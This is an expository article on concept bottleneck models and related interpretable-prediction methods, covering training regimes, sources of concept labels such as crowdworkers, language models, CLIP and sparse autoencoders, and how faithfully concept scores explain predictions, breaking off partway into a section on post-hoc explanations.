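# Concept-based models: predicting through human-interpretable concepts compared with black-box prediction

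## Black-box prediction and prediction through concepts

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that first estimates named properties of the input, called concepts, and then computes its answer from those estimates. For a knee x-ray, the concepts might be a narrowed joint and a bone spur, and the answer a grade of arthritis. For a photograph of a bird, they might be wing colour and beak shape, and the answer a species. Most neural networks go straight from the pixels to the grade or species, which is why people call them black boxes. With a concept-based model, a specialist can read the intermediate estimates and correct one that looks wrong. However, a short list of concepts may hold less information than the whole image, in which case the answers get worse.

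### How a black box learns

A neural network is a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Its input, x, is a list of numbers. For an x-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, these are 262,144 brightness values. The first layer computes many different weighted sums of these values and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Each result is the activation of one "neuron". The next layer does the same with these activations, and after a dozen or more layers the network outputs its prediction of the task label y, such as the arthritis grade.

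Training finds the weights. The training program runs an x-ray through the network and compares the predicted grade with the one radiologists recorded. It then computes a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse, such as the squared difference between the two grades. Backpropagation uses calculus to find whether a small increase or decrease in each weight would lower the loss. The program adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions and repeats the procedure with other x-rays, many thousands of times.

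This loss has no term for the activations in the middle of the network, so any activations that lead to the right grade satisfy it. One neuron may come to respond to bone spurs, another to a mix of bone spurs and film contrast, and a third to a texture that radiologists have no word for. Anyone who has the network can record every activation, but no list pairs each one with a property of the knee.

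Neurons may have meanings even if nobody assigned them, and work from 2026 has made it harder to argue that they have none. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept that a network's concepts need not line up with single neurons, but find that the neurons of language models describe a computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. Sparse autoencoders are second networks trained to re-express activations in more readable units. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, though the figure depends on what counts as a single function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, reports that short descriptions fit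 neurons well. At a different company, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

All of these discoveries were made after training, mostly in language models, and a discovered meaning may not be the one a specialist was looking for. Cammarata notes that smaller networks have coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a larger network has several for particular kinds of car. A radiologist who wants to ask about bone spurs needs exactly that category. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) took a black-box image network that could name bird species and tried to read a fixed list of bird attributes from its activations using weighted sums. The readings were wrong about 9% of the time, compared with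 3% for a network trained on those attributes.

### The concept bottleneck model

Koh and colleagues therefore fix the meaning of one layer in advance. In their notation the prediction is

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x)).$$

The concept predictor g takes the input x and returns k scores, one for each concept on the list. The label predictor f takes only these scores and returns the answer. The input can therefore affect the answer only through k numbers, and this bottleneck gives the concept bottleneck model its name. In the knee model of Koh and colleagues, g reduces 262,144 pixel values to 10 scores.

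An ordinary network trains on pairs (x, y), whereas a concept bottleneck model trains on triples (x, c, y), where c lists the true values of the concepts for that input, such as "bone spur: present". Someone has to supply these concept labels for the training images, but after training the model needs only the image, because g estimates c from it. Concept accuracy measures how well these estimates match the concept labels, and task accuracy measures how well the final predictions match the task labels.

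Almost any neural network can be converted into a concept-based model. Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to k neurons, one per concept, and add a term to the loss that grows as each neuron's output departs from its concept's label. The method is related to feature engineering, an older practice in which programmers write functions that compute useful quantities from the raw input. Here, g instead learns to recognise a concept such as a bone spur from labelled examples.

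Some networks use concepts without having a bottleneck. A multi-task network predicts the concepts and the task label from shared inner layers. It does not compute the label from the concept scores, so changing one score leaves the label and the other scores unchanged. Another design gives the label predictor f both the concept scores and the input itself. The direct input is a side channel, a path by which information reaches f without passing through the named concepts. A model with a side channel is still concept-based in the wide sense, but the strict term covers only models in which f receives nothing but the concept scores.

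Notation varies somewhat in later work. The survey *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) splits the concept predictor into an encoder, which turns the image into a general-purpose list of numbers, and a second function that turns this list into concept scores. The split is convenient because many recent models use an encoder from a large pretrained system, so only the second function has to be built.

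### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose that a label predictor estimates the probability of severe arthritis from three concept scores between 0 and 1, and that training has settled on a starting value of −2.5 and on weights of 3 for joint narrowing, 2 for bone spur and 0.5 for calcification. For one x-ray the concept predictor returns scores of 0.9 for joint narrowing, 0.2 for bone spur and 0.1 for calcification. The total is then

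$$-2.5 + 3(0.9) + 2(0.2) + 0.5(0.1) = 0.65.$$

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns any total t into a number between 0 and 1. Here the total of 0.65 gives a 66% probability of severe arthritis. If all three scores were zero, the total would be −2.5 and the probability about 8%. The concepts together add 3.15 to that starting value, and joint narrowing accounts for 2.7 of it, so a doctor can see which finding contributed most to the prediction.

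A reader can follow the arithmetic only from the concept scores onward. The concept predictor g is itself a deep network, so how it arrived at a score of 0.9 is as obscure as anything in a black box. Some label predictors are also more complex than one weighted sum. For birds, Koh and colleagues used a single layer, with 112 weights for each of 200 species. For knees, they used a small three-layer network, in which no single weight shows how much a bone spur counts. Knab and colleagues find that the single layer is by far the most popular choice in the field.

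Much of the field's evidence comes from the two datasets used for these models. The knee data come from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. They consist of 36,369 observations of 4,172 patients, where each observation is one knee at one visit. The task label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of severity that radiologists assign. Koh and colleagues merge its two lowest levels, which leaves four. The 10 concepts are graded findings of joint narrowing, bone spurs and sclerosis (hardening of the bone) in different parts of the joint. CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Each photograph comes with 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, of which Koh and colleagues keep 112.

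Koh and colleagues left calcification, the third concept in the invented example, out of the real knee model. They dropped every finding that was absent from at least 95% of the training x-rays, because the network had too few positive cases to learn from and because including such findings made the predicted grades less accurate.

### Three ways to train the two parts

Koh and colleagues compare three procedures for training a two-part model, which differ in what the parts train on. Later papers have kept the names they gave these procedures. In the formulas, i indexes the training examples and j the concepts, L_C is the loss on a concept score, and L_Y is the loss on the final answer.

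In independent training the two parts never meet until the model goes into use. The concept predictor learns to match the concept labels, and the label predictor learns to get from the true concept labels to the task label:

$$\min_g \sum_{i,j} L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(c_i),\, y_i\big).$$

This keeps f close to the textbook relationship between findings and diagnosis. However, f trains on correct concept labels and then receives g's estimates as input. If g is bad at spotting bone spurs, f will still give them the full weight that a reliable finding would deserve, because its training did not include g's errors.

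Sequential training removes the mismatch. The concept predictor trains exactly as before. Its weights then stay fixed, and the label predictor trains on the scores that g actually produces:

$$\min_f \sum_i L_Y\big(f(\hat{g}(x_i)),\, y_i\big).$$

The hat on g means that it is already trained. Now f can learn to discount a score that g often gets wrong, but errors in the final answer do not influence g.

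Joint training opens the other direction as well. Both parts train at once on a single weighted loss:

$$\min_{f,g} \sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_C\big(g_j(x_i),\, c_{ij}\big) \Big].$$

Backpropagation carries errors in the answer through f into g, so training can change the concept scores in whatever way improves the answer. This may increase accuracy, but it may also make a score a less faithful measure of the concept it is named after. The score may also come to encode information unrelated to that concept, which researchers call leakage.

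The weight λ (lambda) sets the balance between the task and concept terms. At λ = 0 the concept term disappears, and the model is an ordinary black box with a layer of k neurons; the concept names no longer refer to anything in it. As λ grows without limit, the concept term outweighs everything else, so g is trained to match the concept labels and f is trained on the resulting scores, as in sequential training. Useful values lie between these extremes, and no single value suits every task. Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the best task accuracy while concept accuracy stayed high, which was 1 for the knees and 0.01 for the birds. These values are not directly comparable, because the losses for knees and birds use different scales. On the knee data, a λ of 0.01 was too small to keep the scores close to the concept labels.

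How much the choice of training method matters depends on the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) says that independent training keeps scores closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worst, and that sequential training is a compromise. Koh and colleagues' results only partly support this. On the knee data, the independent model had a slightly larger error than the other two. On the bird data, it misclassified 24.0% of the photographs and the sequential model 24.3%, a difference well within the noise, while joint training reduced the error to 19.9%. The improvement on birds therefore came from letting g adjust to the task, and training f on g's real output brought no measurable benefit.

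No training regime has displaced the others. Knab and colleagues find that joint and sequential training are both widely used, and *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), a study of errors in concept labels, uses independent training for its main experiments. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mixes regimes by adding a term to the training loss that trains the label predictor on the true concept labels as well as the estimated ones. This prepares the label predictor for cases where a user has corrected every concept, since its inputs are then the true values.

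### Soft and hard scores

The scores in the knee example are soft, meaning they are numbers on a scale. Rounding each to yes (1) or no (0) makes them hard. The 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 then become 1, 0 and 0, the total becomes −2.5 + 3 = 0.5, and the probability of severe arthritis falls from 66% to 62%. The change can be larger when a score is less certain. If joint narrowing scores 0.55 and the other two scores stay the same, the soft total is −0.4 and the probability is 40%. Rounding 0.55 up to 1 discards the uncertainty about the narrowing and gives 62% again.

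Soft scores preserve the concept predictor's uncertainty, which is useful when that uncertainty is well founded. Hard scores discard it, but they make the label predictor easier to check. Three yes-or-no concepts allow only eight patterns, so the label predictor can give at most eight different answers, and a person could check them all. With soft scores, two x-rays may receive different answers because one has a bone-spur score of 0.2 and the other 0.3, and that difference may have nothing to do with bone spurs. Knab and colleagues therefore describe soft scores as more prone to leakage.

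A label predictor can also take logits as input. These are the raw totals that the concept predictor computes before the logistic function converts them to probabilities between 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 correspond to logits of 0, about 2.2 and about 4.6, so differences near the ends of the probability scale are larger in logits. Koh and colleagues fed logits to f in their sequential and joint bird models. When they gave f probabilities instead in the joint model, its error rose from 19.9% to 22.4%, perhaps because the logistic function makes training harder. Their knee model uses neither form, since its concepts are grades of severity, which g estimates directly. A few newer models return a probability distribution for each concept rather than a single number.

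Most published models use soft scores, but models with hard scores can be almost as accurate. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* compares the two on three datasets, where their accuracies differ by at most 1.3 percentage points.

### From attributes to bottlenecks

Prediction through named properties is older than the term "concept bottleneck". In 2009 two computer-vision groups published systems built on what they called attributes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which the system had no training pictures. They used a classic table of how strongly people associate 85 attributes with various animals. A system that has learned to detect stripes and hooves on familiar animals can, in principle, recognise a zebra from its row in such a table. Lampert and colleagues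 argued that a lack of training pictures is the normal case, since the world contains tens of thousands of kinds of object and only a few of them have image collections.

Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) worked on face verification, the task of deciding whether two photographs show the same person. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, they trained a yes-or-no classifier for each of many describable traits, such as gender and age, and used the classifiers' outputs to compare faces. Labelling the traits by hand was laborious. Their second method avoided this by measuring how closely a face, or a region of it, resembled those of particular reference people.

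Neither system was a neural network trained end to end, with every layer adjusting to the final answer. Such networks soon predicted more accurately, which left the impression that one had to choose between accuracy and concepts. Attribute models remained in use mainly where training examples were scarce, since a property learned on one class can help with another. Around 2018, the two-step design returned inside deep networks, but only for particular tasks: diagnosing retinal disease, answering questions about pictures, and searching image collections.

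The 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues turned these one-off systems into a general method. It named them concept bottleneck models, described how to convert an existing network into one, and compared ways of training them. It reported task accuracy close to that of black-box models on knee X-rays and, with joint training, not far behind on bird images. It also drew attention to a use that earlier work had not explored, in which a person overwrites a concept score while the model is in use and sees how the prediction changes.

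Of the more than 100 papers that Knab and colleagues surveyed, two date from 2020, two from 2021, six from 2022, 11 from 2023, 33 from 2024 and 50 from 2025. Growth accelerated partly because large models trained on images and text together can propose concepts and detect them without a specialist labelling every picture. Nearly all the surveyed papers address classification, and more than 80% work only with images, so experience with text, tables of measurements, video and time series is still limited.

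## What counts as a concept and where concept labels come from

Koh and colleagues could train their models because other people had already chosen the concepts and labelled the images. Most datasets have no concept labels, so anyone who wants to train a concept-based model on them has to choose the concepts and then find a way to detect them.

Knab and colleagues distinguish concept semantics, which covers which concepts a model uses and what each one means, from concept grounding, which covers how the model connects a concept to patterns in the data. For "bone spur", the semantics is the medical definition, an outgrowth of bone at the edge of a joint. The grounding is the computation that turns an x-ray into a bone-spur score. Either can fail while the other is sound. The definition may be clear while the detector misses half the spurs. Or a detector may respond consistently to something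 else, such as the exposure settings of one hospital's x-ray machine, and be mislabeled "bone spur".

A top-down approach starts with a list of concepts, written by people or a language model, and then trains a detector for each. This suits fields where specialists already know which properties matter. A bottom-up approach uses an algorithm to find recurring patterns in the data, which someone then names. It can find properties that nobody had thought to list.

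### Four hard cases

Bone spurs and striped wings are clearly properties that people can name and recognise, but other cases strain this definition of a concept.

Some properties, such as joint narrowing, come in degrees and are labeled with a grade, which needs a rule for what it compares. Koh and colleagues explain that the decimals in knee grades such as 1.2 and 1.4 record how a knee changed between visits, so a 1.2 in one patient does not mean more narrowing than a 1.0 in another. They dropped the decimals because nobody could work them out from a single x-ray.

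Other properties depend on who is judging. Suppose a model sorts emails and one of its concepts is "time pressure". One reader finds "Could you send this by Friday?" pressing, and another finds it relaxed. The builder could narrow the concept to something checkable, such as "names a deadline within two days", or record the share of readers who feel pressure. The narrow version is easier to detect but misses urgent emails that don't name a date.

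A property may also be present but not visible in the photograph. If a bird faces away from the camera, it may have a striped chest that the photograph doesn't show. "Has a striped chest" and "shows a striped chest" are therefore different concepts, and whoever builds the dataset has to choose one. If the labels describe the bird, a model can match them in such a photograph only by inferring the chest from other visible features, such as the pattern on the back.

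Finally, a network may rely on a texture that predicts disease well but that no radiologist has described. Under the definition, this texture is not yet a concept because nobody can name it, but it could become one. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites a precedent in chess, where researchers extracted concepts that the program AlphaZero had learned and taught them to grandmasters.

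### Labels from people

The most direct way to get concept labels is to have a person look at each input. For the knee x-rays, two radiologists graded overall severity and joint narrowing, and a third reader settled some kinds of disagreement. A single reader judged each of the other findings.

The study assessed the findings other than joint narrowing only in participants who had a severity grade of at least 2 in one knee at some visit. Koh and colleagues followed earlier work and entered zeros for everyone else. A zero for bone spurs can therefore mean that a reader found none or that nobody looked for them. Because the zeros also made most grade 0 knees indistinguishable from grade 1 knees by their concepts, Koh and colleagues merged the two grades.

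The bird dataset CUB relied on crowdworkers, who cost less than radiologists. Labelling every attribute in every photograph took almost 3.7 million yes-or-no judgements, each made by one person who was not a bird expert. Some attributes are so close in meaning that one worker might call a belly red and another might call a similar belly rufous (reddish-brown).

Koh and colleagues reduced this noise by taking a majority vote within each species. If workers marked more than half of the crows in the data as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". They kept only the 112 attributes that applied to at least 10 species after the vote.

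The vote removes random labeling errors, but it also erases real differences between birds of the same species. Koh and colleagues list hidden body parts and differences between the sexes and between young and adult birds as exceptions to their rule. A bird that faces away from the camera is still labeled "striped chest" if most pictures of its species show one. CUB records which body parts are visible in each photograph, but Koh and colleagues did not use this information in training.

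Every training photograph of a species now has the same 112 labels, so a concept predictor could match them by recognising the species and reproducing its labels, without using any pixels from the chest. High concept accuracy on CUB is therefore weaker evidence that a network detects stripes than it would be if the labels described individual photographs. The knee data are better in this respect, because two x-rays with the same grade can have different findings.

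In a few fields, software can compute the concepts, such as some molecular descriptors in chemistry. For most images and texts, human labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for substitutes.

### Concepts from language models

*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model instead of people to propose the concepts, and a vision-language model instead of people to score them. The only human labels it needs are the task labels. The procedure starts from an existing image network and has four steps.

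To propose concepts, the first step, Oikarinen and colleagues asked the language model GPT-3 for the features most important for recognising each class, the things most often seen around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. They included two sample answers in each request and ran it twice because the output varies. When the classes were bird species, they asked only for the important features.

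The resulting list is long and messy, so the second step filters it. One filter deletes phrases of more than 30 characters, and another deletes phrases too close in meaning to a class name, since the concept "robin" would not help explain the prediction "robin". A third removes near-duplicates. The last filter at this stage removes concepts that seem to be missing from the training images, using CLIP, a vision-language model trained on images with their captions. CLIP turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding, and it is trained to give matching images and phrases similar embeddings. The similarity between a photograph and the phrase "striped wings" can therefore serve as a rough concept score. If even the five best-matching training images score low for a phrase, the filter deletes it.

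In the third step, the concept layer learns to imitate CLIP. Each concept score is a weighted sum of the image network's activations. For concept j, let q be the list of these scores over all training images, and let p be the list of CLIP similarities between the same images and the concept's phrase. The program rescales both lists to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, cubes every entry, and adjusts the weights to maximise

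$$\text{sim}(p, q) = \frac{\bar{q}^{\,3} \cdot \bar{p}^{\,3}}{\lVert \bar{q}^{\,3} \rVert \, \lVert \bar{p}^{\,3} \rVert},$$

where the bars mark the rescaled lists. This is the cosine of the angle between the cubed lists, which is 1 when they agree perfectly. Cubing makes the clearest examples count most, since a rescaled score of 3 becomes 27 while a score of 1 stays at 1. A last filter then drops any concept whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

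The fourth step trains the label predictor, a single layer of weighted sums. A penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero, leaving 25 to 35 non-zero ones for each class. A reader can look through that many, whereas a full layer might have thousands per class.

The finished models used 211 concepts for birds and 4,505 for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. They correctly identified 74.3% of the birds, compared with 76.7% for the original network, and 72.0% of the ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.1%. A full run took from a few minutes to 20 hours on one graphics processor.

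However, the grounding rests entirely on CLIP. The concept layer learns from CLIP's similarities, and the filters meant to remove bad concepts use them too. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, examined the filtered bird concepts from this and two similar methods. The Label-Free list included "loud, rasping voice", which no photograph can show, and "a Mohs hardness of 10", which is the hardness of diamond. Another method's list included "a trackpad or mouse". A phrase about a bird's voice may pass the filters because CLIP has learned to associate it with the look of certain birds. The concept's score could then help identify the species, but its name would mislead readers.

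### Directions in a trained network

A builder can also collect a few examples of a concept and search for it inside a trained network, instead of asking a language model for labels. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) does this without changing the network's weights. "Post-hoc" means that the concepts are added after the original training.

For each concept they gather 50 pairs of images, one image in each pair with the concept and one without, and run them all through the network. Each image becomes a point in a space with as many dimensions as the chosen layer has neurons. A simple classifier then finds the flat boundary that best separates the points with stripes from the points without. The arrow at right angles to this boundary is the direction in which "stripes" increases. If a(x) is the list of activations for a new image x, and v is the arrow for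 a concept, the concept score is

$$\frac{a(x) \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a toy network has two neurons with activations (3, 1), and the arrow is (2, 0). Their dot product is 6 and the arrow's squared length is 4, so dividing gives a score of 1.5. The second neuron's activity doesn't affect the score because the arrow's second component is 0. A sparse label predictor then computes the answer from the scores.

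The example images can come from a different dataset than the one used for the task. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took eight dermatological concepts, such as "blue-whitish veil", from a separate collection of skin images for a network that separates benign from malignant skin lesions. The method also needs fewer concept labels. On CUB, an ordinary concept bottleneck model needed 20 times as many to reach similar accuracy.

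If the network is CLIP, no example images are needed, because the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the arrow. Yuksekgonul and colleagues took the words from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts such as "cats have whiskers". They warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialist terms such as "blue-whitish veil". For tasks where the concepts are not enough, they offer a hybrid version that also feeds the raw activations to the label predictor.

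An arrow fitted in this way may not fit its name. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, analyse two causes. One is a mismatch between the example images and the images of the task. An arrow for "stripes" that comes from photographs of zebras and shirts may not pick out the stripes on a small bird. Using a result from the theory of transfer between datasets, they bound the concept error on the task images:

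$$J_{\text{task}} \;\le\; J_{\text{examples}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here J is the average error of the concept scores on each set of images, and d measures how different the two sets are. Ω allows for the limited number of images, and λ is the combined error that the best possible detector would make on both sets. If a concept means the same thing in both sets, λ should be small and d matters most. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate d by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the estimate of d and the weaker the guarantee. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a concept may still transfer well when d is large.

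The other cause is systematic error in machine-made labels. If a vision-language model misses clouds at random, the errors tend to cancel out, and the arrow still points roughly towards clouds. But if it applies the label "clouds" whenever it detects sky, the arrow for "clouds" becomes an arrow for "sky". The share of wrong labels alone therefore does not show how far a concept has moved from what its name means.

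### Concepts found by sparse autoencoders

All these methods begin with a list of concept names. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) argues that people and language models usually write such lists without regard to the training data or the image encoder. The concepts may then fail to capture the variation in the data, or the encoder may be unable to tell them apart. The alternative is to begin with what the network has learned.

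A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding a network's activations from a small number of ingredients. In the version that De Santis and colleagues use, it takes the list of activations a, computes a list of hidden units h, and then tries to recover a from h:

$$h = \text{ReLU}\big(W_E^{\top}(a - b_D) + b_E\big), \qquad \hat{a} = W_D^{\top} h + b_D.$$

The matrices W and the offsets b are adjustable, and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Training minimises

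$$\lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert h \rVert_1.$$

The squared term grows when the rebuilt activations differ from the originals. The other term sums the hidden units' activity, so every active unit adds to the loss. As a result, each image activates only a few units. The autoencoder that De Santis and colleagues trained on bird images had 512 hidden units, and on average, fewer than eight were active per photograph.

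Researchers train sparse autoencoders instead of interpreting single neurons because a network may learn more properties than it has neurons and spread each property over many of them. A sparse autoencoder can use only a few units at a time, so it reconstructs the network's activations best when each unit stands for a property that recurs across images, such as a long tail. If single neurons are as easy to interpret as Cammarata argues, autoencoders may help less than their users assume.

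The units come without names. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) notes that an autoencoder can have more than 100,000 of them, too many for people to name by hand. The usual solution is to collect the inputs that activate a unit most and have a language model describe what they have in common. The procedure in *Concepts from Representations* also has a language model rate each candidate concept. It drops concepts that get a low rating because they are hard to see, do not help tell the classes apart, or describe something incidental such as the background.

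De Santis and colleagues built concept bottleneck models from such units. They removed the units that were almost never active. For each remaining unit, they showed the multimodal language model GPT-4.1 10 images that strongly activated the unit, with the relevant regions highlighted, and 10 that did not activate it. Half of the non-activating images closely resembled the activating ones, to force a precise description. GPT-4.1 then named the unit, without using a class name. Merging near-identical names left 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

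De Santis and colleagues trained a new concept predictor rather than using the autoencoder's units directly as concept scores, because "a concept name is only a hypothesis" about what a unit responds to. GPT-4.1 labelled about 1,000 images per concept as showing the named property or not, and the predictor learned from these labels. In Knab and colleagues' terms, the autoencoder suggests the semantics, and the model then gets a new grounding that matches the name. Naming cost about $0.02 per concept and labelling about $0.14.

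De Santis and colleagues compared methods by allowing each an average of five concepts to account for 95% of the total contributions to a class's score. Under this limit, their model was less accurate than the black box on birds (73.7% compared with 76.7%), ImageNet (72.2% compared with 76.2%) and, by the widest margin, skin lesions (72.8% compared with 79.4%). The Label-Free method's accuracy on birds fell to 58.1% under the same limit, which means that much of its usual accuracy comes from many small contributions.

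Their new concept predictors also learned their concepts well, at least as measured against GPT-4.1's own labels. Those labels can be wrong, and this measurement would not detect the errors. For example, the concepts for ordinary moles included some terms for skin tone. De Santis and colleagues suspect that highlighting the skin around a mole slightly altered its appearance and that GPT-4.1 overinterpreted the change.

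### Choosing a small set

A list of 2,648 concepts is too long for anyone to check. Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *AnyBottle*, address this by keeping only the concepts that a task needs. They begin with a large pool of unnamed autoencoder units and a "teacher", which is a black-box predictor trained for the task. A "student", the concept-based model, then grows by one concept per round:

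1. A least-squares fit predicts the teacher's outputs as closely as possible from the concepts chosen so far. The remainder R is the part of the outputs that these concepts fail to explain.
2. The program takes the images with the largest remainders and compares which regions the teacher and the student rely on. Regions that matter to the teacher and not to the student are blind spots.
3. Units that are active in the blind spots of several images go on a shortlist.
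4. Each shortlisted unit gets the score ‖cᵀR‖ / ‖c‖, where c is the list of its activations over all images. The score is high if the unit's activity lines up with the remainder. The unit with the highest score joins the student, which then trains again.

The rounds end when the student is nearly as accurate as the teacher or stops improving. On a set of ten easily distinguished classes, round 11 added a unit for toothed chains, which helped the student recognize chainsaws, and round 15 added one for small spheres, which helped it recognize golf balls.

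| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy relative to the teacher (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easily distinguished classes | 34 | +0.3 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 15 types of machine | 110 | +0.3 |
| 102 kinds of flower | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

The same method worked on text. With about 94 concepts for news topics and 100 for sentences from biomedical abstracts, the student models scored within 0.2 points of their teacher models.

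A final round of training prepares the label predictor to work with any number of concepts. Each training step keeps only the first few concepts in order of discovery, with the cut-off chosen at random, and sets the rest to zero. In use, the model can stop adding concepts as soon as its confidence is high enough. It passed 90% confidence with two concepts on one photograph of a gorilla, but took 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photograph of a polar bear.

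Stammer and colleagues name the units last, when only a few dozen or a few hundred remain, so they can use a method that takes more work per unit. An AI agent tests a proposed name by generating or editing images and checking how the unit responds. They did not verify the accuracy of the agent's names, and they still want a person to review them. They also point out that the selection favors agreement with the teacher. If the teacher relies on a spurious cue, such as a ruler that doctors tend to place beside suspicious moles, the student will probably acquire a concept for rulers, though a person reading a short list of names has a fair chance of noticing it.

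### How well machine labels match human ones

Debole and colleagues tested the labels by giving three vision-language models the concept lists from three human-labelled or synthetic datasets, so that only the labels could differ. CLIP scores the similarity between an image and a text, and a small classifier for each concept converted these scores to yes or no. Grounding DINO searches an image for anything described in words. LLaVA generates text answers to questions about an image. The datasets were CUB, with 112 concepts; CelebA, photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts besides the task label; and Shapes3d, computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts for colour, size and shape.

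In the table, precision is the share of a model's "present" labels that match the reference labels, and recall is the share of the reference "present" labels that the model found. Both are averages over concepts.

| Labelling model | Shapes3d: precision / recall | CelebA: precision / recall | CUB: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
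| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

The low figures for CelebA may partly reflect the human labels, some of which are subjective, such as "attractive" and "big lips". Subjective labels can't explain the low figures for Shapes3d, where the program that draws each scene determines the correct labels. Debole and colleagues suggest that artificial scenes are too unlike the photographs these models learned from. The wording of the list probably contributed too, because it divides size into eight steps, from "miniscule" to "enormous", and a "slightly big" object can't be told from a "big" one in a single picture.

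The high figures for CUB are probably somewhat inflated. LLaVA's prompt began by naming the species, so LLaVA could answer from general knowledge of that bird without finding the property in the photograph. De Santis and colleagues report a similar flaw in the original labelling method built on Grounding DINO, which checks each concept only on images of classes already linked to that concept. If Debole and colleagues kept that design, it would have raised the detector's score too.

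De Santis and colleagues ran a stricter test of GPT-4.1, using 293 of the original CUB attributes and 25 random photographs for each. GPT-4.1 agreed with the human labels 65.9% of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5% when also given 25 example photographs. Showing it one photograph at a time instead of a grid of 25 increased agreement to 74.0%. De Santis and colleagues caution that some disagreement comes from the crowdworkers' own mistakes. All four labelling models are well behind the best models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

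Poor concept labels can go unnoticed because they don't always worsen the final predictions. De Santis and colleagues found that a model can be fairly accurate even when its "concepts" are random words. Debole and colleagues compared models that predict gender on CelebA. A Label-Free model had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99, and a model trained on human concept labels had 0.95. They also measured how often each model gave a concept a higher score in an image with the property than in one without it. The model trained on human labels reached 0.75 and the Label-Free model only 0.41. Guessing would give 0.5, and noisy labels should pull a score towards 0.5 and not below it, so the 0.41 deserves some caution. Still, the model trained on human labels had the best concept scores on all three datasets in the study.

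### Cost, coverage and certainty

Human labels give the most certainty that a concept matches its name, provided that they describe the individual image, but they are expensive, so the lists stay short. A language model can extend a list to thousands of concepts at almost no cost, though only with properties that someone has already put into words, and CLIP may not recognise the specialist ones. Post-hoc directions need about 100 example images per concept, and confidence in them falls the less those images resemble the task's images. Sparse autoencoders can find properties that nobody has listed, but the names given to those properties are guesses at first.

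Spending more on machine labels improves them only to a limited extent. De Santis and colleagues estimate that showing GPT-4.1 one image at a time would raise the cost of labelling ImageNet from $370 to $9,250 and the time from days to months. In their bird test, this method raised agreement by less than five percentage points. Debole and colleagues suggest combining sources instead, with people labelling only the concepts that machines label badly. A short concept list such as AnyBottle's makes that more affordable. The saving is smallest for skin lesions, where 447 concepts remain and a dermatologist would have to check them.

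## What the concept scores explain about a prediction

Suppose a concept bottleneck model grades a knee as severely arthritic, and its highest concept score is the one for joint narrowing. A doctor would naturally conclude that the model predicted severe arthritis because the joint is narrow. That conclusion holds only if four premises are true:

1. Each score tracks the concept in its name. The joint-narrowing score is high because the x-ray shows a narrow joint.
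2. Each score tracks nothing else.
3. A person can follow the step from the scores to the label.
4. The prediction would change if the concepts were different ones. A model built on findings about bones should behave differently from one built on, say, terms from astronomy.

If all four premises are true, the scores explain the prediction faithfully, meaning they show what it depended on. The second premise needs separate treatment because a score can match its concept label almost perfectly and still carry extra information in its decimals. Researchers have tested the other three by changing parts of the image, trying label predictors that people can read, and replacing the concept list with nonsense.

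### Explanations made after training

Most explanations of neural networks are post-hoc: someone makes them for a network whose builders never required it to be explainable.

A saliency map colours each pixel by how strongly a small change to that pixel would change the network's output. On a knee X-ray, it may highlight one edge of the joint, but the viewer has to guess whether the network responded to a bone spur there, a narrow gap between the bones or a scratch on the film.

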